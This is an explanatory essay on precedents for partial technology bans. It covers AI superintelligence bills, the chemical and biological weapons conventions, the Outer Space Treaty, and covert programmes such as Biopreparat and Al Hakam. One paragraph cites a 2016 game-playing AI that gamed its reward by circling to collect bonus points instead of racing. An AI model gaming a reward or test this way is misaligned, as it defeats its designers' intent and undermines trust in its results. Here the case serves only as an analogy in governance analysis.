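# Precedents for banning a technology's most dangerous form while permitting its benign uses

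## What does it mean to ban one form of a technology and allow the rest?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would outlaw one form of the technology and leave the rest legal. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes stopping the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His main target is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Tool AI, which does bounded tasks under human direction, would stay legal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a similar idea to the US Congress. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to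 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Aguirre points out that governments have limited technologies before, including nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. One can study whether and why such limits worked, as a question of law and history, without first settling anything about AI.

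These cases are hard because the dangerous form of a technology is often nearly the same as the useful one. A dual-use technology has both a permitted civilian purpose and a prohibited or dangerous one. A rocket that can put a weather satellite into orbit can also, with some changes, carry a warhead to another continent, and both uses need much the same engineers, fuels and guidance systems. Governments could ban all rockets, but then they would have no weather satellites. So they look for a dividing line, a legal test that separates the prohibited form of a technology from the permitted forms. A partial ban depends entirely on this line, because having a rocket is not automatically a breach, as it would be under a total ban.

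### Kinds of dividing line

Some bans are purpose-based, meaning they depend on what an object or activity is for. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as farming, medicine or research. This definition still applies when somebody synthesises a new molecule. But inspectors cannot measure intent directly, so they have to infer it from circumstantial evidence such as quantities, packaging and paperwork.

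Other laws list what they ban by name. US drug law puts heroin on its most restrictive schedule but lets doctors prescribe codeine, a close chemical relative. A police laboratory can tell the two apart without knowing their intended use. But a list covers only the substances its drafters knew about. In the 1980s underground chemists sold slightly altered versions of listed drugs that were not on any schedule. In 1986 Congress extended the law to substances "substantially similar" to the listed ones, which covered the new drugs but made the law vaguer.

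A function-based rule covers a thing because of what it does or can do, regardless of its design or its owner's purpose. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in America, regulated any vehicle that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention.

Other rules draw the line at a measured quantity, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. The limit is a proxy threshold, meaning that the measured quantity stands in for the danger the rule is aimed at. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 56, but lawmakers use speed because a radar gun can measure it.

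Finally, a law can draw the line at a stage of development or at a date. British law lets licensed researchers keep a human embryo in culture for no more than 14 days, and US federal law lets civilians own machine guns only if they were registered before a cut-off in May 1986.

Most real regimes mix these approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, supplements its purpose test with lists of chemicals that inspectors watch more closely than others. This makes sense because a list can add clarity, while the purpose test can still cover whatever the list omits.

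### Precise rules and broad standards

After choosing what kind of line to draw, a lawmaker still has to decide how precisely to word it. Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is set before anyone acts ("55 miles per hour") and a standard if a court or an official supplies much of the content afterwards ("drive safely"). In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analyzed this choice in economic terms. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to determine the right content in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding what they may do and for judges reviewing what they did.

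Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s each time. If R is greater than S and s is greater than r, the rule costs less in total once the number of applications exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). Driving happens millions of times a day, so a numerical speed limit is worth working out, but a similarly precise rule is probably not worth writing for conduct that comes up once a decade.

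A ban on a catastrophic technology may rarely lead to a trial, but it is applied every time a laboratory or company near the line works out which side it is on. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. For a speeding driver this is a matter of degree, but after an epidemic or a nuclear explosion, a court's finding that the conduct was unreasonable does little good.

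Both considerations push a partial ban towards precise rules. But the difficulty in writing a good rule is mostly in knowing what the danger will look like, and lawmakers don't know that when a technology is young. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a precise rule with a standard that requires judgment. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that the proposed department would adjust every year. Its permanent ban applies to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, which somebody would have to judge.

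Kaplow distinguishes precision from simplicity. "Drive safely" is simple but vague. A speed limit that varied with the weather, the road surface and the weight of the vehicle would be precise but very complicated, and drivers might follow it less well than a cruder limit.

### How a line misses its target

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, describes two ways a rule can fail to match its purpose. It uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of the rule "no vehicles in the park" and terms from another legal philosopher, Frederick Schauer. If the rule's only purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry loudspeakers in on foot. Both faults differ from vagueness,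 and would remain even if a court settled whether a bicycle is a "vehicle".

An over-inclusive partial ban hurts people who make and use the forms it was meant to permit, and an under-inclusive one hurts the people it was meant to protect. Some of either error is usually worth tolerating. Schauer's example is the speed limit, which forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but which most people would still prefer to an instruction to be careful.

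The institute calls this failure governance misspecification, meaning that a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric. The idea comes from technical research on AI safety. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a higher score would go with a faster finish. The program scored higher by circling in one spot, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses while crashing into other boats. Researchers distinguish what the designers wanted (win the race), what they specified (score points) and what the finished system does (go in circles). A law similarly has a purpose, a text, and the effects that follow once officials and courts interpret and enforce it.

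The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits one use of spaceflight and permits most others. In it, the United States, the Soviet Union and other states agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then turned out to have the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which launched a warhead onto an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it had gone all the way round. According to the institute, an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once. By that definition the system did not violate the treaty, although it let the Soviet Union strike from space and avoid the American early-warning radars. The United States responded by extending its warning systems to detect such missiles. In 1979 the Soviet government agreed to wording that named fractional orbital missiles in SALT II, an arms treaty that the US Senate never ratified.

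This treaty already had a gap when it was signed, because Soviet engineers had started on the system several years before 1967. The main change afterwards was that everybody knew about the gap. The institute therefore seems too kind to the drafters when it lists the treaty among measures that were sound when they took effect and that technology then overtook.

### Why proxies drift

Other lines fit well enough at first but later stop fitting, sometimes because the technology changes. When Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, it expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, and it made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties to the music industry. The Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. Households never adopted digital tape and instead copied music from their computers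 onto portable players. When the record companies sued the maker of an early player, the Rio, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply. The judges acknowledged that their reading would gut the statute, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer first.

A broadly worded ban can cover things its drafters did not foresee, as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 did. Congress had in mind "black boxes", physical gadgets for unscrambling copyrighted material, but the text forbids trafficking in any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" made mainly for that purpose. Pirates ended up using free software instead of black boxes, and the law covered both the software and web pages that merely linked to it. This put the statute in conflict with constitutional protection for speech until the courts upheld it. The institute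 counts this as misspecification because Congress banned more than it meant to. One could also say that the broad wording served its purpose, since people were now using software to break the encryption, but that it burdened programmers and publishers whom nobody had considered.

Nevada's driverless-car law was also too broad, and the problem appeared much sooner. Its definition covered automatic collision avoidance and other driver-assistance features already common in new cars in 2011, because those systems also briefly controlled the car without the driver. Applied as written, the law would have subjected most new models to rules meant for fully autonomous vehicles. The legislature repealed the law and wrote a more detailed definition.

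The other reason for drift is that people look for ways around the rule. Once a number or a phrase decides what is legal, everyone who wants the forbidden result has a reason to seek it just outside the wording, so using the proxy as the test makes it a less reliable guide to the danger. Economists call this Goodhart's law. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the pattern in AI testing, where the usual response to a worn-out benchmark is to build a better one. This helps for a while, but it treats each failure as an isolated fault and leaves in place the pressure that caused it.

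The institute recommends avoiding proxies where possible, writing the law's purpose into its text, reviewing the rule at intervals and amending it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. These remedies are harder to apply to a treaty than to a statute, because amending a treaty means persuading other governments, some of which may want to keep the gap.

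### Four tests of whether a line held

People mean quite different things when they say a ban "held." The following questions distinguish these meanings and apply to every precedent below.

1. Did those bound by the line stay on the permitted side?
2. Did others detect violations in time to act on them?
3. Did the wording survive new techniques?
4. Did the permitted uses flourish?

Compliance concerns only those bound by the ban, so a state that never signed a treaty cannot break it, though its conduct may still make the treaty pointless. Detection has to be early as well as accurate, because finding a weapons programme a decade late does little to enforce the ban. How early a violation can be detected depends a good deal on distinguishability, which is how easily an outside observer can tell the prohibited use from the permitted one. The question about permitted uses matters because a government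 can always stop the dangerous form by suppressing the whole technology. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the research or products that would have existed without the ban.

On these questions, the orbital ban had mixed results. The Soviet Union complied with a literal reading of the treaty, and the United States learned of the new system early enough to adapt its radars. The wording failed almost immediately, but civilian satellites multiplied. Whether the treaty seems a success or a blunder therefore depends on whether one judges it only by compliance or only by its wording.

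A ban is tested only if some state has a reason to break it. The same article of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to install nuclear weapons on the Moon. No state is known to have done so, but this is very weak evidence that the prohibition restrains anyone, because it is hard to see what a government would gain from a warhead that takes days to arrive. The ban on weapons in orbit was tested, because the Soviet Union had the rockets and a clear military reason to want a bomb that could approach from a direction American radar did not cover.

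## How do the bans on biological and chemical weapons leave civilian science legal?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 base their bans on purpose. They prohibit holding germs and poisons for hostile use but let vaccine makers, farmers and water companies work with the same materials. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what a well-worded ban achieves with and without inspection, although biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry.

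### The general purpose criterion

In Article I of the biological convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents.

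The chemical convention starts from a very broad category, the toxic chemical. This is any substance whose chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The exemption for permitted purposes applies to these chemicals and to their precursors, the ingredients from which people make them, but only in types and quantities that fit the purpose. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

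- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Diplomats call this test the general purpose criterion. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, everything relevant to the convention is prohibited unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that match that purpose.

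Sometimes the quantity of an agent is enough to show that it is not meant for peaceful use. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to relax muscles and smooth wrinkles. A vial contains a few billionths of a gram, so one gram would fill more than a hundred million vials, and a government with a kilogram could not plausibly claim it was for patients. In other cases the type matters more. A maker of livestock vaccine needs a weakened strain of anthrax, but a virulent strain dried into particles small enough to inhale would be very hard to justify.

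The type and quantity of chlorine someone holds do little to show whether it is a weapon, because waterworks legitimately keep tonnes of it. During Syria's civil war, government helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns. Treatment plants use the same gas, and it became a chemical weapon because of what its holders intended to do with it.

This wording has continued to work well as science has advanced. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The chemical treaty's lists did not include it, but the attack was still a clear violation because smearing a nerve agent on a door handle served no permitted purpose. The parties added Novichoks to the lists the following year. The biological convention works the same way. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports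 that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli. That work is lawful because it has a peaceful purpose, but the convention's 1972 text would prohibit a designed virus meant to spread disease among people.

Purpose is hardest to judge in protective work, because scientists may need to make a weapons agent to test a vaccine or gas mask against it. Two governments can disagree about whether the same experiment is defensive.

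### What surrounds the line

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely civilian industry uses them.

| Category | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nitrogen mustard, a blister agent and an early cancer drug | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, only for research, medicine or protection |
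| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that is one step from mustard gas | For this chemical, plants declare activity above one tonne a year, and inspectors may visit those above ten tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those above 200 tonnes |
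| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

These quantities are proxy thresholds that determine only who must report and who may be inspected, not what counts as a weapon. A hundred kilograms of thiodiglycol bought to make mustard gas is illegal even though nobody has to declare it. The thresholds can therefore be crude without creating a loophole in the ban, which is an advantage over a law in which the threshold itself determines what is banned.

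The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs this system for the treaty's 193 parties (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). On routine inspections, OPCW staff check a plant's declaration against its equipment and records. The treaty also lets one party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another. The accused government cannot refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Asking might reveal a government's intelligence sources, and the government would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

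The biological convention has almost none of this. It has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but no inspectorate. A support unit with a handful of staff helps organise meetings. Governments are supposed to exchange annual reports on their high-security laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants, but the treaty does not require these reports and many governments don't file them. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia complained in 2022, alleging violations at American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

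The difference comes partly from when the treaties were written. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, many officials thought them of little military use, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so negotiators settled for a promise without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, so the promise alone did not restrain one of the countries it was most important to restrain.

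### The failed protocol of 2001

In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add an inspection system. The draft protocol would have required governments to declare their defence programmes and the civilian sites most suited to making weapons. Inspectors would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the text even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

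The American government gave three main reasons. Drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would take trade secrets, and a company's most valuable secret may be a living cell strain, which can be stolen with a tiny sample. Officials worried that visits to defence laboratories would show an enemy which diseases the country could not treat. They also doubted that inspectors would catch any violators.

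This last doubt has a solid technical basis. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, and its makers have to buy the ingredients. Bacteria multiply, so a producer can grow a dangerous quantity from a vial within days, then sterilise the tanks. Lewis notes that negotiators once considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also grow biological agents. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme.

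Inspections can deter cheating without being reliable. If each visit to a plant that is violating the ban has only a 10% chance of finding something suspicious, ten independent visits have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A government planning to cheat must also keep false records, train its staff to lie and avoid the sites that inspectors know best, which makes its weapons programme slower and more expensive.

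But the same arithmetic can support the sceptics. If one plant in a thousand is guilty and inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of innocent ones, visiting a thousand plants would cast suspicion on about ten innocent ones and would usually miss the guilty one. Repeat visits are also not independent, since a cover story that works once will probably work again. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the value of inspection depends a good deal on what happens after a suspicious finding. Inspectors who can return, interview people and ask for shipping records get much more from a weak first clue than inspectors who have to give a verdict after a single visit.

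Inspection can also protect the owners of legitimate factories, for whom a few days of intrusive questions would be much better than a military strike. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Lewis describes the suspicion as biological, but American officials at the time said that a soil sample contained a precursor of the nerve agent VX. Their evidence has not held up well. Sudan had not yet joined the chemical convention, so the OPCW could not inspect the plant.

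The objection about trade secrets seems weaker, because the chemical industry had the same worry. American chemical manufacturers helped work out the chemical treaty's confidentiality rules and then lobbied for its ratification. Drug companies had more to lose from a stolen sample, but the chemical precedent suggests negotiators could have dealt with much of the problem through rules on what inspectors may see and take away.

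### The record of the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared arsenals. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. These countries gave up weapons they had spent decades building, but the record covers only stocks that governments chose to declare.

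Syria also had undeclared stocks. It joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks.

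Inspectors detected Syria's violations reasonably well, but enforcement mostly failed. They reported gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration for years, but they could not make the government answer, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Inspectors got to the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

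Britain accuses Russia of several violations. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero in November 2026, blames Russian operatives for the Salisbury attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. It also says that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok-type agent in 2020 and was "highly likely" killed with epibatidine in 2024. Epibatidine is a poison found in certain frogs, and pharmacologists have studied it as a painkiller. Russia denies responsibility for these poisonings. They would have required far less material than routine industrial inspections could find, so a better inspection schedule would probably not have prevented them.

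The inspectors also need money. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force the organisation to cut core activities, including its work in Syria. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) had expressed concern about a growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use around the world.

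The chemical weapons ban has barely disturbed civilian chemistry. Manufacturers still make phosgene for plastics and thiodiglycol for dyes, and their main burden is paperwork and an occasional inspection.

### The law-enforcement exemption

Law enforcement is the most troublesome purpose that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. One reason for the stricter military rule is that troops who are gassed cannot tell whether the gas is lethal, and may retaliate with something worse. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of breaking this rule. According to a British statement, a Ukrainian national report concluded in November 2026 that they had, using methods that met the OPCW's standards. Britain wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

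The treaty defines riot-control agents narrowly, as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But it permits the use of chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" implies that police may use other chemicals too. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces ended the siege by pumping in an aerosol of powerful drugs related to fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, to knock everyone out. The drugs killed more than 100 hostages.

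Several governments feared that a state could develop and stockpile such agents in the name of policing and then have them ready for war. In December 2021 the parties decided, by a large majority and over Russian opposition, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. A single party's vote can defeat a formal amendment, so they narrowed the loophole by recording the decision as an understanding of the existing text. Russia can therefore argue that it never agreed to the new reading. The decision also covers only aerosols, so it leaves open which chemicals police may use in darts.

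### Verification talks in late 2026

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they made it one of seven topics for a new working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block the result.

Its draft report would recommend that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, set up a further group on compliance and verification, but it would not create inspections. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, the draft would have that group develop concrete measures to detect and deter violations, possibly including legally binding ones.

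Even this has been difficult. CBW Events reported from the February 2026 session that some delegations insist verification works only if it is legally binding, while others would combine binding and voluntary measures. The United States wanted the talks to cover only Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy or divert existing stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, under which states share biological technology for peaceful purposes. The dispute is partly about what the treaty permits. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing argument between states that want easier access to materials and expertise and states that want to keep the right to refuse risky exports.

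In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a clear change of tone, since the US government had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Little followed, and according to The Trench, the United States submitted no working paper to the group's meeting that December. At a lunchtime event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. Some of these uses seem sensible, and Fluegel adds that AI could scan public information for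 hints of covert programmes. But nobody he describes expects AI to fill the gap alone. Software can compare a laboratory's declaration with its purchases and publications only if the laboratory has made one, and somebody still has to inspect the laboratory when they don't match.

According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text at least informally by the end of August 2026, including almost all the passages on what the verification talks might cover. Agreement is further off than that figure suggests, because all of the text is provisional until the whole report passes, and at the start of that session delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. Economic sanctions, export controls and the future role of consensus remained in dispute, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent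 sessions.

The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, in CBW Events, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. Moving the work there might improve investigations after an attack. But the protocol does not restrict what a country may develop or keep, so the problem of checking laboratories, unsolved since 1972, would remain.

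## How were weapons programmes hidden inside permitted civilian industry?

The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa each ran a biological weapons programme behind organisations that claimed a civilian purpose, such as making vaccines or animal feed. All three governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, though Iraq ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. Germany had similarly used civilian aviation to hide military work after the First World War, when the victors let it build airliners but not bombers. The victors defined the banned aircraft mostly by measured limits on performance, so the German case gives some idea of whether a more precise rule would have made the biological programmes harder to hide.

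### Biopreparat

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Officially a civilian enterprise, it did make drugs and vaccines, and by the 1980s it was responsible for most of the country's biotechnological production. It also ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Roughly half the staff at its about forty research and production sites developed weapons, while the other half worked on cures and antidotes.

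A vaccine institute was very good cover for a weapons programme, because it has to keep dangerous microbes, employ microbiologists and buy equipment for growing bacteria. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), which draws on Communist Party papers, declassified Western documents and interviews with Soviet scientists, describes a secret effort inside Biopreparat, code-named Ferment, to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. According to a review of the book, the Soviet programmes, civilian and military together, employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992.

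With so many people involved, the programme also had to keep secrets from its own staff. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about high-level decisions, including the Defence Ministry's plans for using the weapons. The scientists who later talked could therefore describe their own laboratories in detail but knew much less about what the generals intended.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first important insider to talk. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, when Biopreparat was about sixteen years old, and described a Soviet programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Biopreparat's first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), left for the United States in 1992 and provided much more detail.

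Pasechnik's information led the American and British governments to press Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts kept some areas closed and evaded many questions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's facilities. Teams visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia would not open its military laboratories and the visits stopped. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

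### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet programme was nearly exposed ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people sometimes catch anthrax by eating infected livestock. American agencies thought the victims had inhaled spores from a military microbiology laboratory in the city.

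The Soviet government kept foreign investigators out, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Outsiders couldn't tell whether fewer than 100 people had died or closer to 1,000, according to the National Security Archive. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who doubted the American explanation. The US intelligence agencies behind it had also accused the Soviet Union of spreading toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, and investigators, with Meselson's help, had found that accusation unsubstantiated.

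Meselson got into the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had lived and spent their days. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, so this pattern was very hard to explain except by a cloud of spores drifting from the laboratory. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

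Fifteen years passed between the accident and the publication of scientific proof of its cause. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, though his account is second-hand.

A leak alone would not have proved that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, because the convention permits defensive work with anthrax. The laboratory also belonged to the Defence Ministry, not Biopreparat, so Western governments learned almost nothing from the outbreak about the civilian half of the programme.

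### Al Hakam

After the Gulf War the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors had far stronger powers than any arms treaty provides. They could go anywhere in the country, and trade sanctions were to continue until Iraq complied. They still took four years to establish that Al Hakam was a weapons factory.

Iraq's Al Hakam plant began mass-producing anthrax bacteria in 1989, but Iraqi officials told inspectors that it made protein for chicken feed and a bacterium that farmers spray on crops to kill insects. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* recounts that they showed professionally made samples of both products. Early on, inspectors noted that Al Hakam and several vaccine plants had equipment that could be used for civilian or weapons production, but according to the United Nations (2003), they found no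 conclusive evidence of weapons work. They later noticed costly design features that an animal-feed plant didn't need. This was suspicious, but a dictatorship might overspend on a feed plant for many other reasons.

In autumn 1994, as the Iraq Inquiry describes, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The method is basically bookkeeping:

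unexplained quantity = imports − documented use − remaining stock

Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 and said it was for diagnosing patients, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Much of the imported media also came in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small containers because growth media spoils after opening. Iraqi officials produced paperwork to explain the difference, and the inspectors proved that it was forged.

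The discovery came in March 1995, when at least two Security Council members were pressing to end the sanctions. The discovery persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major programme, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. In July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them. UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in 1996.

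Iraq claimed that it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but inspectors could never verify this. Because Iraq had lied before, it was easy to believe that some weapons remained, and the United States and its allies cited these supposed weapons when they invaded in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. Much of the intelligence about mobile biological laboratories had come from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

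### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government hid Project Coast, its military programme for chemical and biological weapons, behind private companies. The programme began in 1981, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, and Wouter Basson, an army doctor, led it. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria, did most of the biological work, and Delta G Scientific handled the chemicals. Both looked like ordinary commercial laboratories, which could lawfully study poisons and germs for makers of drugs or pesticides. Bale's *South Africa Project Coast* describes how the military financed them through private bank accounts and how the programme also used other firms and university laboratories.

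Project Coast was tiny compared with Biopreparat and had a different aim. Bale considers its most characteristic activity to be developing hard-to-trace poisons for assassinating enemies of the state. In 1989 somebody poisoned the clothes of Frank Chikane, a clergyman and anti-apartheid leader, who nearly died. Adriaan Vlok, the minister in charge of the police at the time, pleaded guilty in 2007 to attempting to murder him.

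The military always maintained that Project Coast was purely defensive. Investigators first looked into its front companies for financial reasons. In the early 1990s the government privatised the companies, and insiders acquired state assets worth more than 50 million rand for as little as 350,000, according to the Mail & Guardian. Oppermann (1997), in *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast*, reported that Roodeplaat's ten shareholders became millionaires when the military closed the project at the end of 1992. These gains interested the government's fraud office. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and then found trunks of Project Coast documents that he had kept.

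The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid period, held public hearings on the project in 1998. The programme had begun about seventeen years earlier, and the government that set it up had since lost power. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb took part in the commission's inquiry and wrote the standard history, *Project Coast* (2002). It also draws on evidence from Basson's criminal trial, which ended in his acquittal in 2002.

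### German aircraft and the Nine Rules

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force and halted all aircraft manufacture for six months. The Allies extended the halt until May 1922, partly because German firms kept hiding equipment from inspectors. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German aircraft registration, describes how some companies cut the inspectors' approval stamps out of damaged aircraft and fitted them to better ones. Others hid engines behind false walls. In February 1922 the inspectors counted 190 aircraft that German firms had built or started during the ban, including about a hundred Junkers F 13 airliners. They settled for taking a quarter of them.

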